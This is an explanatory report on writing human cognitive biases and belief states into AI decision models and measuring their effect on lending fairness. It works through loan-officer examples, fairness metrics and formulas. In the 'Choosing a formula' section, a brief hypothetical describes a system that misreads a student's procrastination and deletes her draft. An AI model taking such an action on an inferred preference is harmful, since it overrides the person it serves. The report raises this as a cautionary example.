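# Modelling human cognitive biases and beliefs in AI systems and measuring their effect on fairness

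## What cognitive bias, belief state and fairness mean here

Modelling human cognitive bias means writing down, as a formula or a program, the systematic errors in people's judgements and choices, so that a computer system can allow for them. Psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists have studied these errors since the 1970s, and *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of known biases at about 200. These biases matter for AI because many systems learn from records of what people chose, and many others advise people who then make the choice. When the choice is about a loan, a job or bail, a bias may also harm one group more than another. Knowing that the bias exists doesn't show whether it does, so researchers have to measure its effect.

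The word "bias" has two common meanings. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement or choice from a stated standard. "Systematic" excludes random error, which balances out on average (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*). In law and everyday speech, "bias" more often means unequal treatment of groups. This report uses "disparity" for that second meaning, defined as a difference in decisions or outcomes between two groups, whatever produced it.

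### One rejection, four explanations

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for a loan of 100. If the applicant repays, the bank earns 20; if not, it loses 60. Applicants with files like this one repay 80% of the time, so approving earns the bank 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 on average. An officer who cares only about the bank's profit should approve the loan, but this officer rejects it.

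She may have the wrong repayment rate. If she thinks such applicants repay 70% of the time, she expects approval to yield 14 − 18 = −4, so rejecting is correct given what she believes. The error is in her belief state, which is what she takes to be true, and with what probability, when she decides.

She may have the right figure but not want to lend to this person. If she dislikes lending to him as much as losing 8, approval is worth 4 − 8 = −4 to her. This dislike is a preference. Her reward function is a numerical statement of what she is trying to obtain, and it includes this dislike.

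Or she may know that 80% of such applicants repay, but feel that a fourth good one is unlikely because she has just approved three files in a row. She lowers her estimate for this applicant to 70% and gets −4 again. This is the gambler's fallacy, a cognitive bias in which people expect chance to even itself out over a short run. Her belief about this applicant is as wrong as it was with the mistaken figure, but this time the error comes from a rule that will push her the same way after the next run of approvals. A bias can also change a decision without changing any belief. An officer who counts every loss at one and a half times its size gets 16 − 18 = −2 even though all her probabilities are correct.

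Finally, she may have slipped. A common way to write random error into a decision model (a formula or program that gives the probability of each choice) is the one that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected value. With rejection worth nothing and approval worth $V$, this gives

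$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{e^{\alpha V}}{1 + e^{\alpha V}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how closely choice follows value. At $\alpha = 0$ the officer is tossing a coin; as $\alpha$ grows she almost always takes the better option. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $V = 4$, she rejects 27% of the time for no reason beyond noise. With $V = -4$, she rejects 73% of the time. So one rejection is some evidence against pure noise, and no evidence whatever between the false figure, the distaste and the fallacy, since all three give −4.

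Researchers can distinguish a cognitive bias, a false belief and a preference by changing the circumstances of a decision. Shuffling the files changes how the gambler's fallacy affects each applicant. Supplying the true repayment rate should correct a false belief but leave a preference against a group unchanged. In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this second test on loan officers from Chilean banks, who approved women's requests at a rate 18% lower than men's. They showed the officers official statistics on women's higher repayment rates. The biased officers updated their beliefs but discriminated as much as before, which points to preference.

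### When a bias becomes a disparity

The gambler's fallacy is an example of a bias that doesn't target any group. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, analysed an experiment in which working loan officers in India each screened sessions of six real, previously processed applications in random order. When officers received flat pay regardless of accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the drop was 23 points, enough to reverse 9% of decisions. These mistakes are serious, but when the order is random, applicants from every group are equally likely to follow an approval, so on average the mistakes should affect all groups equally.

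However, the error was more than twice as strong among the same paper's baseball umpires when pitches were near the edge of the strike zone and hard to call. If loan officers are similar, a group with more borderline files will receive more of the reversals, even though the officers never look at group membership.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, found that limited attention, a general human constraint, widened the gap in loan approvals between applicants of low and high socioeconomic status. They studied about 146,000 retail loan applications at a large Chinese bank, where software assigned the files, so some officers were busier than others for reasons unrelated to the applicants. From the least busy tenth of the workload range to the busiest, review time fell by about 53% for low-status applicants and 38% for high-status applicants.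 Approval rates for the low-status group dropped by 39 to 45% of their average level, depending on how the researchers sorted applicants, while those for the high-status group held steady or rose slightly.

Whether that is a cognitive bias depends on the standard, which is why the definition requires a stated one. The hasty rejections depart systematically from what an officer with unlimited time would decide. Huang and colleagues stress that they may be entirely rational for an officer whose attention takes effort. They had no data on defaults, so they could not say whether the hasty rejections hurt the bank. The gap between the groups exists whether the rejections are considered biased or rational.

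Disparities can also arise without cognitive bias. The Chilean officers' preferences produced one. Statistical discrimination, in which people act on beliefs about a group, accurate or not, can also produce them. So can what Schwartz and colleagues call systemic bias, in which institutional rules favour some groups without anyone being consciously prejudiced. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US lender whose software made every approval and pricing decision. They still traced differences between groups to the software's risk estimates, which were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers.

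### Three uses for a model of bias

An AI system may need a model of human bias to infer what people want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can accurately predict when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value. In one of their simulations, an agent eats at a doughnut shop two times out of three. A model that ignores temptation implies that the agent prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for agents that overweight immediate rewards, gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the vegetarian café.

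Another use is predicting how people will respond to advice. In an experiment in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw a system's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. A model for this purpose has to predict the revision, including any effect of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. The model can be useful even if it is wrong about people's reasons, at least while the advice is similar to the advice in its training data.

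Auditing past decisions also requires a standard to compare them with. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, distinguishes two ways a judge may predict badly. The judge may respond to irrelevant signals or combine information by a faulty rule. A court can address the first problem by hiding the irrelevant signals from its judges, but that won't correct a faulty rule.

### From belief to training data

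All three uses depend on records of human decisions, and those decisions partly determine what gets recorded. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) formally models how this process begins. Each bank starts with beliefs about the returns from lending to each group and uses them to decide which applicants to approve. It observes a profit or loss only on loans that it approved and the applicant accepted. An overly optimistic bank therefore learns of its mistake by losing money, but a bank that wrongly expects a group to default lends it little and collects little evidence of the mistake.

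The decision can also change the outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a lender that rates an applicant as high-risk and charges them a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. The results then become training data for the next model, which learns about repayment only from people who received loans, just as a hiring model learns about skill only from people who were hired.

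Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. Researchers can't reliably fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same details on file if the officer saw something in the interview that never reached the file. A bias in the officer's beliefs can affect who gets a loan, and therefore whose repayment outcomes appear in the training data. The resulting gap in the records can be mistaken for a fact about the applicants.

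### Four measures from one table

The table below gives invented decisions on 200 loan applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Each applicant has either a clean credit record or a marked one. Because the example is invented, it can include whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, which no real bank knows.

| Group and record | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these | Approval rate |
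|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 60 | 48 | 20 | 8 | 56/80 = 70% |
| A, marked | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 6/20 = 30% |
| A, all | 70 | 52 | 30 | 10 | 62/100 = 62% |
| B, clean | 30 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 28/40 = 70% |
| B, marked | 30 | 12 | 30 | 6 | 18/60 = 30% |
| B, all | 60 | 36 | 40 | 10 | 46/100 = 46% |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates in the two groups. Here they are 62% and 46%, a gap of 16 points.

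Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this measure for two reasons, both of which the table illustrates. First, the officer could close the gap by approving 16 more group B applicants who would all default, which would help nobody. Second, an officer who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 70% of A and 60% of B, and so fail the test.

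Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires the same approval rate in each group among people who would repay. In the table that rate is 52/70 = 74.3% for A and 36/60 = 60% for B, a gap of 14.3 points. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. Their approval rates are 10/30 = 33.3% for A and 10/40 = 25% for B, a gap of 8.3 points, so the decisions fail both requirements. The officer with perfect foresight meets both.

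The remaining measure is disparity among otherwise similar people. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) defines a version called conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates across groups among people who match on a limited set of "legitimate" factors. If the credit record is the legitimate factor, the officer approves 70% of clean files and 30% of marked ones in both groups, so the gap is zero.

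That zero depends heavily on what counts as "legitimate". Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the more general principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment, given a measure of similarity suited to the task. Such a measure is hard to find. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants with equal experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's, and offers no ready answer for how far apart they are. Sometimes the factor used to match people is itself in dispute. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, discuss a tenant-screening program that scored people on criminal records, although police in the United States are more likely to stop and arrest Black and Brown people.

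### Why the measure comes before the model

Suppose the officer now develops a bias. A marked file she approved last month ended in a memorable default, which makes such defaults seem more common to her than they are. This is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. She halves her approvals of marked files in both groups, among future repayers and future defaulters alike.

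| Gap between A and B, in percentage points | Before the bias | After the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 16 | 22 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay (equal opportunity; half of equalised odds) | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| Approval rate among those who would default (other half of equalised odds) | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Approval rate among people with the same record | 0 | 0 |

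The bias is harmful as measured by demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but harmless when similar people are compared. The figures are all calculated correctly. They differ because the officer treats marked files the same whoever submits them, but group B has three times as many marked files.

The same thing happens in real lending. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas gave 334 Turkish loan officers real business loan applications with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Men and women had equal approval rates, but officers were 26% more likely to require a guarantor when the applicant was a woman. Comparing only approval rates would have missed this difference. Coots and colleagues found that the American lender aimed for above-average returns on loans to Black borrowers, which looks like harsh pricing. But it earned 7.7% a year on those loans, against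 8.3 to 8.8% on other groups' loans, which suggests that the pricing was lenient for the risk.

An auditor also has to choose between kinds of fairness because a system cannot, in general, satisfy them all at once. Hardt and colleagues cite a result from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score calibrated within each group, so that a predicted 80% chance corresponds to an 80% rate in both, will not in general satisfy a condition equivalent to equalised odds. Public opinion is only a partial guide to the choice. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information on how well a model could perform for each racial group. When they learned that performance differed between the groups, they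 often judged it fairer to preserve the difference, especially where it matched an imbalance in the training data.

US law doesn't settle the matter either. A long-standing rule of thumb in employment treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The officer's ratio was already below that, at 46/62 or 0.74, before her bad memory. But Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2022 that courts and regulators had no uniform test, and federal policy has changed since. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing claims of disparate impact in August 2026. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations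 sued the federal consumer finance bureau in October for cutting back three fair-lending protections.

The choice of fairness measure also determines what a model of the officer must include. For demographic parity, the model needs only how much her bias shifts approvals in each group. For equal opportunity, it needs the bias's effect on applicants who would have repaid, including those she rejected, even though nobody could observe whether they would have. Comparing similar applicants requires the details she saw in each file and a decision about which of those details she was entitled to use.

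## Writing a known bias into a decision model

Most systems that learn from human choices use a decision model with no cognitive bias in it. This model, noisy rationality, is the formula for the loan officer's random slips, extended to any number of options. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$,

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$, and the sum covers every available action. The parameter $\beta$ is the $\alpha$ of the loan example, so a higher value means less noise. Researchers also call the model Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. It has a part in training chatbots too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and a second model learns from the comparisons which answers to reward. Horter, Markham and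 colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that the standard method applies this formula to each pair, typically with one fixed $\beta$ for every rater and every comparison.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several decent arguments for the formula, among them that it adds the fewest assumptions to certain constraints taken from observed behaviour, and that it can describe someone who has to use energy to find out which option is best. The formula also keeps the odds between two options fixed when a third appears. If the loan officer could refer a file to her manager as well as approve or reject it, her odds of approving over rejecting would stay the same. This makes the mathematics easy, but it is an assumption about people that could be false. The formula is also a strange account of human limits. As *Learning the Preferences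 of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, a person who followed it exactly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly and then choose at random.

### Why noise cannot represent a systematic error

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Nobody would conclude from her behaviour that she likes losing sleep over deadlines and missing them.

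A noisy-rational model with any $\beta$ above zero makes the best option the most likely one. Suppose a student starts nine papers out of ten too late, when an earlier start would have served her better each time. If the model correctly assigns the early start a higher value, adding noise can raise the predicted rate of late starts to 50% but no higher. To predict 90%, it must assign the late start a higher value, with $\beta$ times the difference in value equal to $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The model therefore fits her behaviour by getting her preferences backwards, and data from more papers only makes the wrong estimate more certain.

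Noise also has no direction, so, as Shah and colleagues point out, a system that assumes noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A system that models the planning fallacy would correct for underestimation. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which simulates investors in financial markets, models random and systematic errors separately. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) notes that noisy rationality is still widely used despite this failing.

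### Delay: hyperbolic discounting and short horizons

To write a bias down, it helps to have the unbiased calculation in front of you. For decisions that unfold over time, that is the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The value $V$ of a situation is the value of the best action available in it. An action's value is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next situation $s'$, averaged over the possible next situations using their probabilities $P$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards by a constant proportion for each step of delay. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) produced a range of biases by altering one part of this equation at a time. Noisy rationality, for instance, replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions.

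Changing how rewards shrink with delay gives hyperbolic discounting. A reward of $A$ at a delay of $D$ days is worth

$$\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Take $k = 0.2$ and a choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31. The 100 dollars are worth 100/7 = 14.3 and the 110 dollars are worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the person decides to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later the choice is between 100 dollars now, worth 100, and 110 tomorrow, worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, and the person takes the 100. Nothing has changed except the date. With these numbers, the switch comes when the smaller payment is five days away and both sums are worth 50.

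Constant-rate discounting can't produce this switch, because one extra day always multiplies value by the same $\gamma$. A short planning horizon can't produce it either, though it makes people look shortsighted, as hyperbolic discounting does. Chan and colleagues model a short horizon by running the Bellman calculation for only $h$ steps, so that rewards within $h$ steps count in full and later ones not at all. The table shows what each rule implies for the two choices.

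| Discounting rule | 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 110 | 110 |
| Constant rate, $\gamma = 0.85$ | 100 | 100 |
| Seven-day horizon | 110 | No preference |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 0.2$ | 100 | 110 |

A decision model needs more than a discount formula, because a plan also depends on what the person expects to do later. Evans and colleagues wrote two versions of an agent. The naive agent assumes that its future self will weigh rewards as it does today. It takes the shortest path to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in for a doughnut. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in and takes a longer route. In the equations, the two differ only in the delay they use to predict a choice $d$ steps ahead. The naive agent discounts rewards as seen from today, while the sophisticated agent resets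 the delay to zero, as it will be when the moment comes. The agent is a short program of two functions that call each other, and changing one argument switches between the versions.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the Bellman equation no longer holds, so standard planning methods that rely on it stop working (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025, *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*). Chan and colleagues used a substitute that keeps the one-step form and replaces the bracket with $(r+V)/(1+kV)$. Another option is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every delayed reward by one fixed penalty and then discounts at a constant rate. With a penalty of 0.85 and a daily rate of 0.99, it also chooses 100 today and 110 in a month. Earlier work had described exactly how people who discount this way behave on long tasks, but only when the constant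 rate was 1. *Delta Matters*, by Akagi and Kurashima, extended that description to other rates.

### Chance: overconfidence and pessimism

A person may discount perfectly well but misjudge what will happen. Chan and colleagues model this by altering $P$. One of their formulas raises every probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P_n(s') = \frac{P(s')^n}{\sum_{x} P(x)^n}$$

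When $n$ is above 1, likely outcomes seem even likelier, which matches what Shah and colleagues call overconfidence. When $n$ is below 1, all probabilities move towards 50%. The loan in the earlier example earns 20 with probability 80% and loses 60 otherwise. At $n = 2$, the officer puts the probability of repayment at 94% and values the loan at 15.3 instead of 4. At $n = 0.5$, she puts it at 67%, values the loan at −6.7 and rejects it.

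Pessimism would also make her reject the loan. That formula multiplies each probability by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A negative $\omega$ shifts weight to bad outcomes. With $\omega = -0.005$, her estimate of the chance of repayment falls from 80% to 73%, and she values the loan at −1.7.

One rejected loan isn't enough to tell whether an officer is underconfident or pessimistic, but when an applicant is unlikely to repay, the two biases shift the officer's estimate in opposite directions. If the true chance of repayment is 20%, the underconfident officer estimates it at 33%, because she pulls every estimate towards the middle, while the pessimist estimates it at 14%.

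### Losses: prospect theory

In prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman changed how people value outcomes and how they weigh probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. The 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. A separate function replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight:

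$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

with $c = 0.61$ for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance as only 61%. This looks like underconfidence, but here the officer may know the true probability perfectly well and still give it the wrong weight in her choice.

For the loan, the gain of 20 has a value of 14.0 and a weight of 0.61, while the loss of 60 has a value of −82.6 and a weight of 0.26. The total is 8.5 − 21.2 = −12.7, so she firmly rejects the loan, assuming she feels the bank's losses as her own.

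That result depends heavily on the reference point. Suppose the officer regards a profit of 20 as normal. Repayment then counts as 0, default as a loss of 80, and rejecting the loan as a certain loss of 20. Rejecting is now worth −31.4 and approving −27.3, so the same officer with the same parameters approves. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so whoever writes the model has to supply the reference point.

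The parameters deserve some caution because they are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and certain sums over three sessions. Of the 25, 22 were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and took risks on unlikely gains and likely losses. But individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble again in another session, the correlation averaged only 0.55, so the medians may describe a particular person badly. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The students' median of 2.25 is above that range. The difference hardly matters for this loan, because any figure above 1.33 leads to rejection when probabilities and amounts are undistorted.

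The newer loss-aversion figure may not suit the 1992 formula if the rest of the formula is left unchanged. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value, weighting and noisy-choice functions to experimental data and found that the parts interact significantly, so a parameter estimated alongside one set of functions may not suit another.

### Attention: value-guided construal

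All the formulas so far assume that the person considers everything relevant and then processes it badly. People also leave things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified picture of a task a construal, and propose that people choose one by weighing its usefulness against its complexity. If $c$ is the set of things a person attends to, its value is

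$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for a world containing only the things in $c$, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan does in the real world, and $|c|$ is the number of things the person attends to, each of which lowers the construal's value by 1. The choice of construal is noisy, as before, and its probability grows exponentially with the construal's value.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driver overtaking a slow car, with another car in the passing lane and a third parked at the roadside. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that overtaking safely is worth 10, a plan that overlooks the car in the passing lane is worth 2 on average, and 1 is subtracted for each car the driver attends to. Attending to the slow car alone scores 2 − 1 = 1. Adding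 the car in the passing lane raises the score to 10 − 2 = 8. Adding the parked car lowers it to 10 − 3 = 7, because it takes attention without improving the plan. The driver will most likely attend to the two moving cars.

This driver is limited, but not yet biased in what she notices. Banerjee and colleagues add a term to the score to represent habits of attention that don't depend on the current goal. If a parked car's door once opened in front of her, she might give parked cars a bonus of 2. Attending to all three cars then scores 9 and becomes the most likely choice. In the researchers' own simulation, an agent with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over one icy patch but avoids another. With a strong bias, it drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars. The researchers built this model to infer a driver's bias from how they drive.

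Ho and colleagues tested the basic formula on people. In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model applied a penalty of 1 for each step and each obstacle attended to, so attending to an obstacle was worthwhile only if it saved more than one step. The formula predicted which obstacles people reported noticing.

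The researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for planning but lay far from the best route, to test whether people were simply remembering whatever was near their path. The predictions held in these mazes too, and they held after the researchers controlled for the memories of two other groups, one that had looked at the same patterns without planning and one that had followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's path. This is unusually good evidence for a formula of this kind, although it comes from mazes.

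The method is harder to apply to larger problems. Ho and colleagues computed the value of every possible set of obstacles, which meant 128 sets for seven obstacles, but a loan file with 30 items has over a billion possible sets. They also say that the procedure isn't meant to describe the steps people go through in their heads. Still, the formula could be used to represent the busy Chinese loan officers who skimmed some applicants' files, by raising the penalty for each item considered as the workload grows and seeing which items drop out first.

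### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a person's bias often makes their aims easier to infer, rather than harder, if the system has an accurate model of that bias.

They simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. An observer who knew the bias exactly watched the behaviour and updated the probability of each reward function. Given enough behaviour to watch, the observer inferred the reward function better from people with some strength of the bias than from perfectly rational people. This held for every bias except their version of loss aversion.

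Rational people with different aims often do the same thing. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and drivers differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared a lot, they tried to overtake by going off the road. Going off the road is bad driving, but an observer can infer from it that the driver cares a lot about speed.

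| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the true aims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

An observer guessing among the four possible reward functions would get 25%. The percentages are log losses, which average the logarithm of the probability, converted back to probabilities. The observer learned almost nothing from watching the most farsighted driver.

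Even random noise in a person's choices can help an observer infer what she values. A perfectly rational loan officer approves every loan with a positive value, so her approvals show only that each loan was worth more than zero to her. A noisy officer with $\beta = 0.25$ approves a loan worth 4 to her 73% of the time and a loan worth 8 to her 88% of the time. An observer who knows her $\beta$ can work out how much she values each loan from how often she approves loans like it. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from rational choices but can learn it completely from noisy ones.

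These results all come from simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to check against. The advantage also depends on modelling the bias correctly. An observer that treats a biased person as merely noisy could end up worse off than if it had not watched at all.

### Choosing a formula

Several formulas will usually fit the same behaviour, and they can imply very different aims. Shah and colleagues point out that someone could explain the late student by hyperbolic discounting. The system might then conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again. As with the rejected loan, changing the circumstances can help distinguish between the formulas. Moving both payments a month into the future distinguishes hyperbolic discounting from a short horizon, and a risky applicant distinguishes underconfidence from pessimism.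 One could show the student how long her last few papers took, which should lead her to start the next one earlier if she had misjudged the time, but should have less effect if the trouble was temptation.

The best formula for a system also depends on its job. Moore and colleagues studied a simulated health app that decides when to nudge people towards a distant goal such as finishing physical therapy. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the app can treat a hyperbolic person as a constant-rate discounter with $\gamma = e^{-k}$ and never miss a nudge the person needs. With $k = 0.2$, $\gamma$ is 0.82, and the modelled person prefers 100 dollars to 110 at every delay. This is wrong about the choice a month away, but it errs towards impatience, so the app sends unnecessary nudges rather than missing needed ones. They then derived another constant rate that causes fewer unnecessary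 nudges. When the app had to learn about its environment as it went, constant rates beat the correct hyperbolic model. A constant rate wouldn't help a system that has to infer what people want from a preference reversal, because no constant rate can produce one.

Horter and colleagues avoid writing out the biases altogether. They keep the noisy-rational formula but give every comparison its own $\beta$. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then

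$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a judgement and $m$ how sharply the discount sets in. They tested this on constructed data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. A model trained with the varying $\beta$ gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against about 1.7% with a fixed $\beta$ and 42.4% with no such training.

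The gap is large, but the method works by ignoring suspect judgements. Because $\beta$ never falls below zero, it can't turn a wrong judgement into a right one, so some raters must have got the answer right. Accuracy was 82.7% when half the judgements were biased and 53.5% when five in six were. The method also needs a language model that can detect the bias. For the four types of bias that the judge detected at close to chance, the improvement was at most 1 percentage point. The biased judgements were simulated, so we don't yet know how well the method would work with real raters.

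Writing a bias by hand is enough when experiments have already shown its direction and rough form in a similar task. Its strength needn't be exact. Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong parameter still did better than one that assumed noise in many cases, and so did a model that confused a short horizon with a low $\gamma$. Shah and colleagues, who studied how to learn biases from data, agree that anyone who already knows the biases should use them.

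The gambler's fallacy among loan officers is a good candidate for modelling. Chen and colleagues measured its direction and size in working officers, and a single parameter that lowers the estimated chance of repayment after each approval would capture most of what they found. An officer who is also tired, loss-averse and inattentive to part of the file is much harder to model, because each added trait brings another parameter and another way to explain the same rejection.

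## Modelling what a person believes

A system that predicts a loan officer's decisions or advises her must model what she believes as well as how she reasons.

The usual way to represent a belief state is to give each possible state of the world a probability. Suppose an applicant's employer might be about to close, and the officer puts the chance at 20%. She then reads a headline about the firm losing orders. Such headlines appear 60% of the time when a firm is about to close and 15% of the time otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state $s$ by the chance of seeing the observation $o$ in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

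$$b_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, b(s)}{\sum_{x} P(o \mid x)\, b(x)}$$

The officer multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by the probability of seeing the evidence if that outcome is true. This gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for closure and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for survival, so she now puts the chance of closure at 50%. A real officer may update more or less than this, or start from a mistaken probability for a whole group of applicants. A model can represent the first error by changing the update and the second by changing the starting probabilities.

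### From an action back to a belief

An observer can't see the officer's probabilities but can see what she does. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether she read the headline and considers both possibilities equally likely. An officer who puts the chance of closure at 50% asks for a guarantor 90% of the time. One who puts it at 20% asks 20% of the time. This officer asks for a guarantor, so

$$P(\text{read it} \mid \text{asked}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

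The observer is now 82% sure that she read the headline and expects closure with probability 50%. If she hadn't asked, the figure would have been 11%. This inference is inverse planning applied to beliefs rather than aims.

The 0.9 and 0.2 come from a decision model, so any mistake in that model carries over to the inferred belief. If half of all officers were so cautious that they asked for a guarantor 90% of the time whatever they believed, the request would be weaker evidence, and the 82% would fall to 62%.

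The observer can recover some of this certainty by watching another decision. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a simple way to do the calculation: list every combination of the unknowns, give each a starting weight, and, after each action, multiply each weight by the probability of that action under that combination. In the table below, the officer's other file comes from an applicant at a different, healthy firm, and she doesn't ask for a guarantor. The probability of not asking is 80% for an ordinary officer and 10% for a very cautious one.

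| Officer | Before watching | After she asks for a guarantor | After she asks for none on the other file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the headline, ordinary | 25% | 31% | 68% |
| Missed the headline, ordinary | 25% | 7% | 15% |
| Read the headline, very cautious | 25% | 31% | 8.5% |
| Missed the headline, very cautious | 25% | 31% | 8.5% |
| Total for having read it | 50% | 62% | 76% |

The other file helps only by showing that she probably doesn't always ask, since it contains no information about the headline. Without such variation, many combinations of aims and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a similar problem shared by economics and machine learning, in which many reward functions fit the same choices.

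### Bayesian theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others want and believe "theory of mind". Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Bayesian theory of mind* (2011) that people do this with a calculation similar to the one above. In their model, an onlooker assumes that the person being watched sees part of the world, updates a belief about the rest, and tends to choose actions that serve their desires given that belief.

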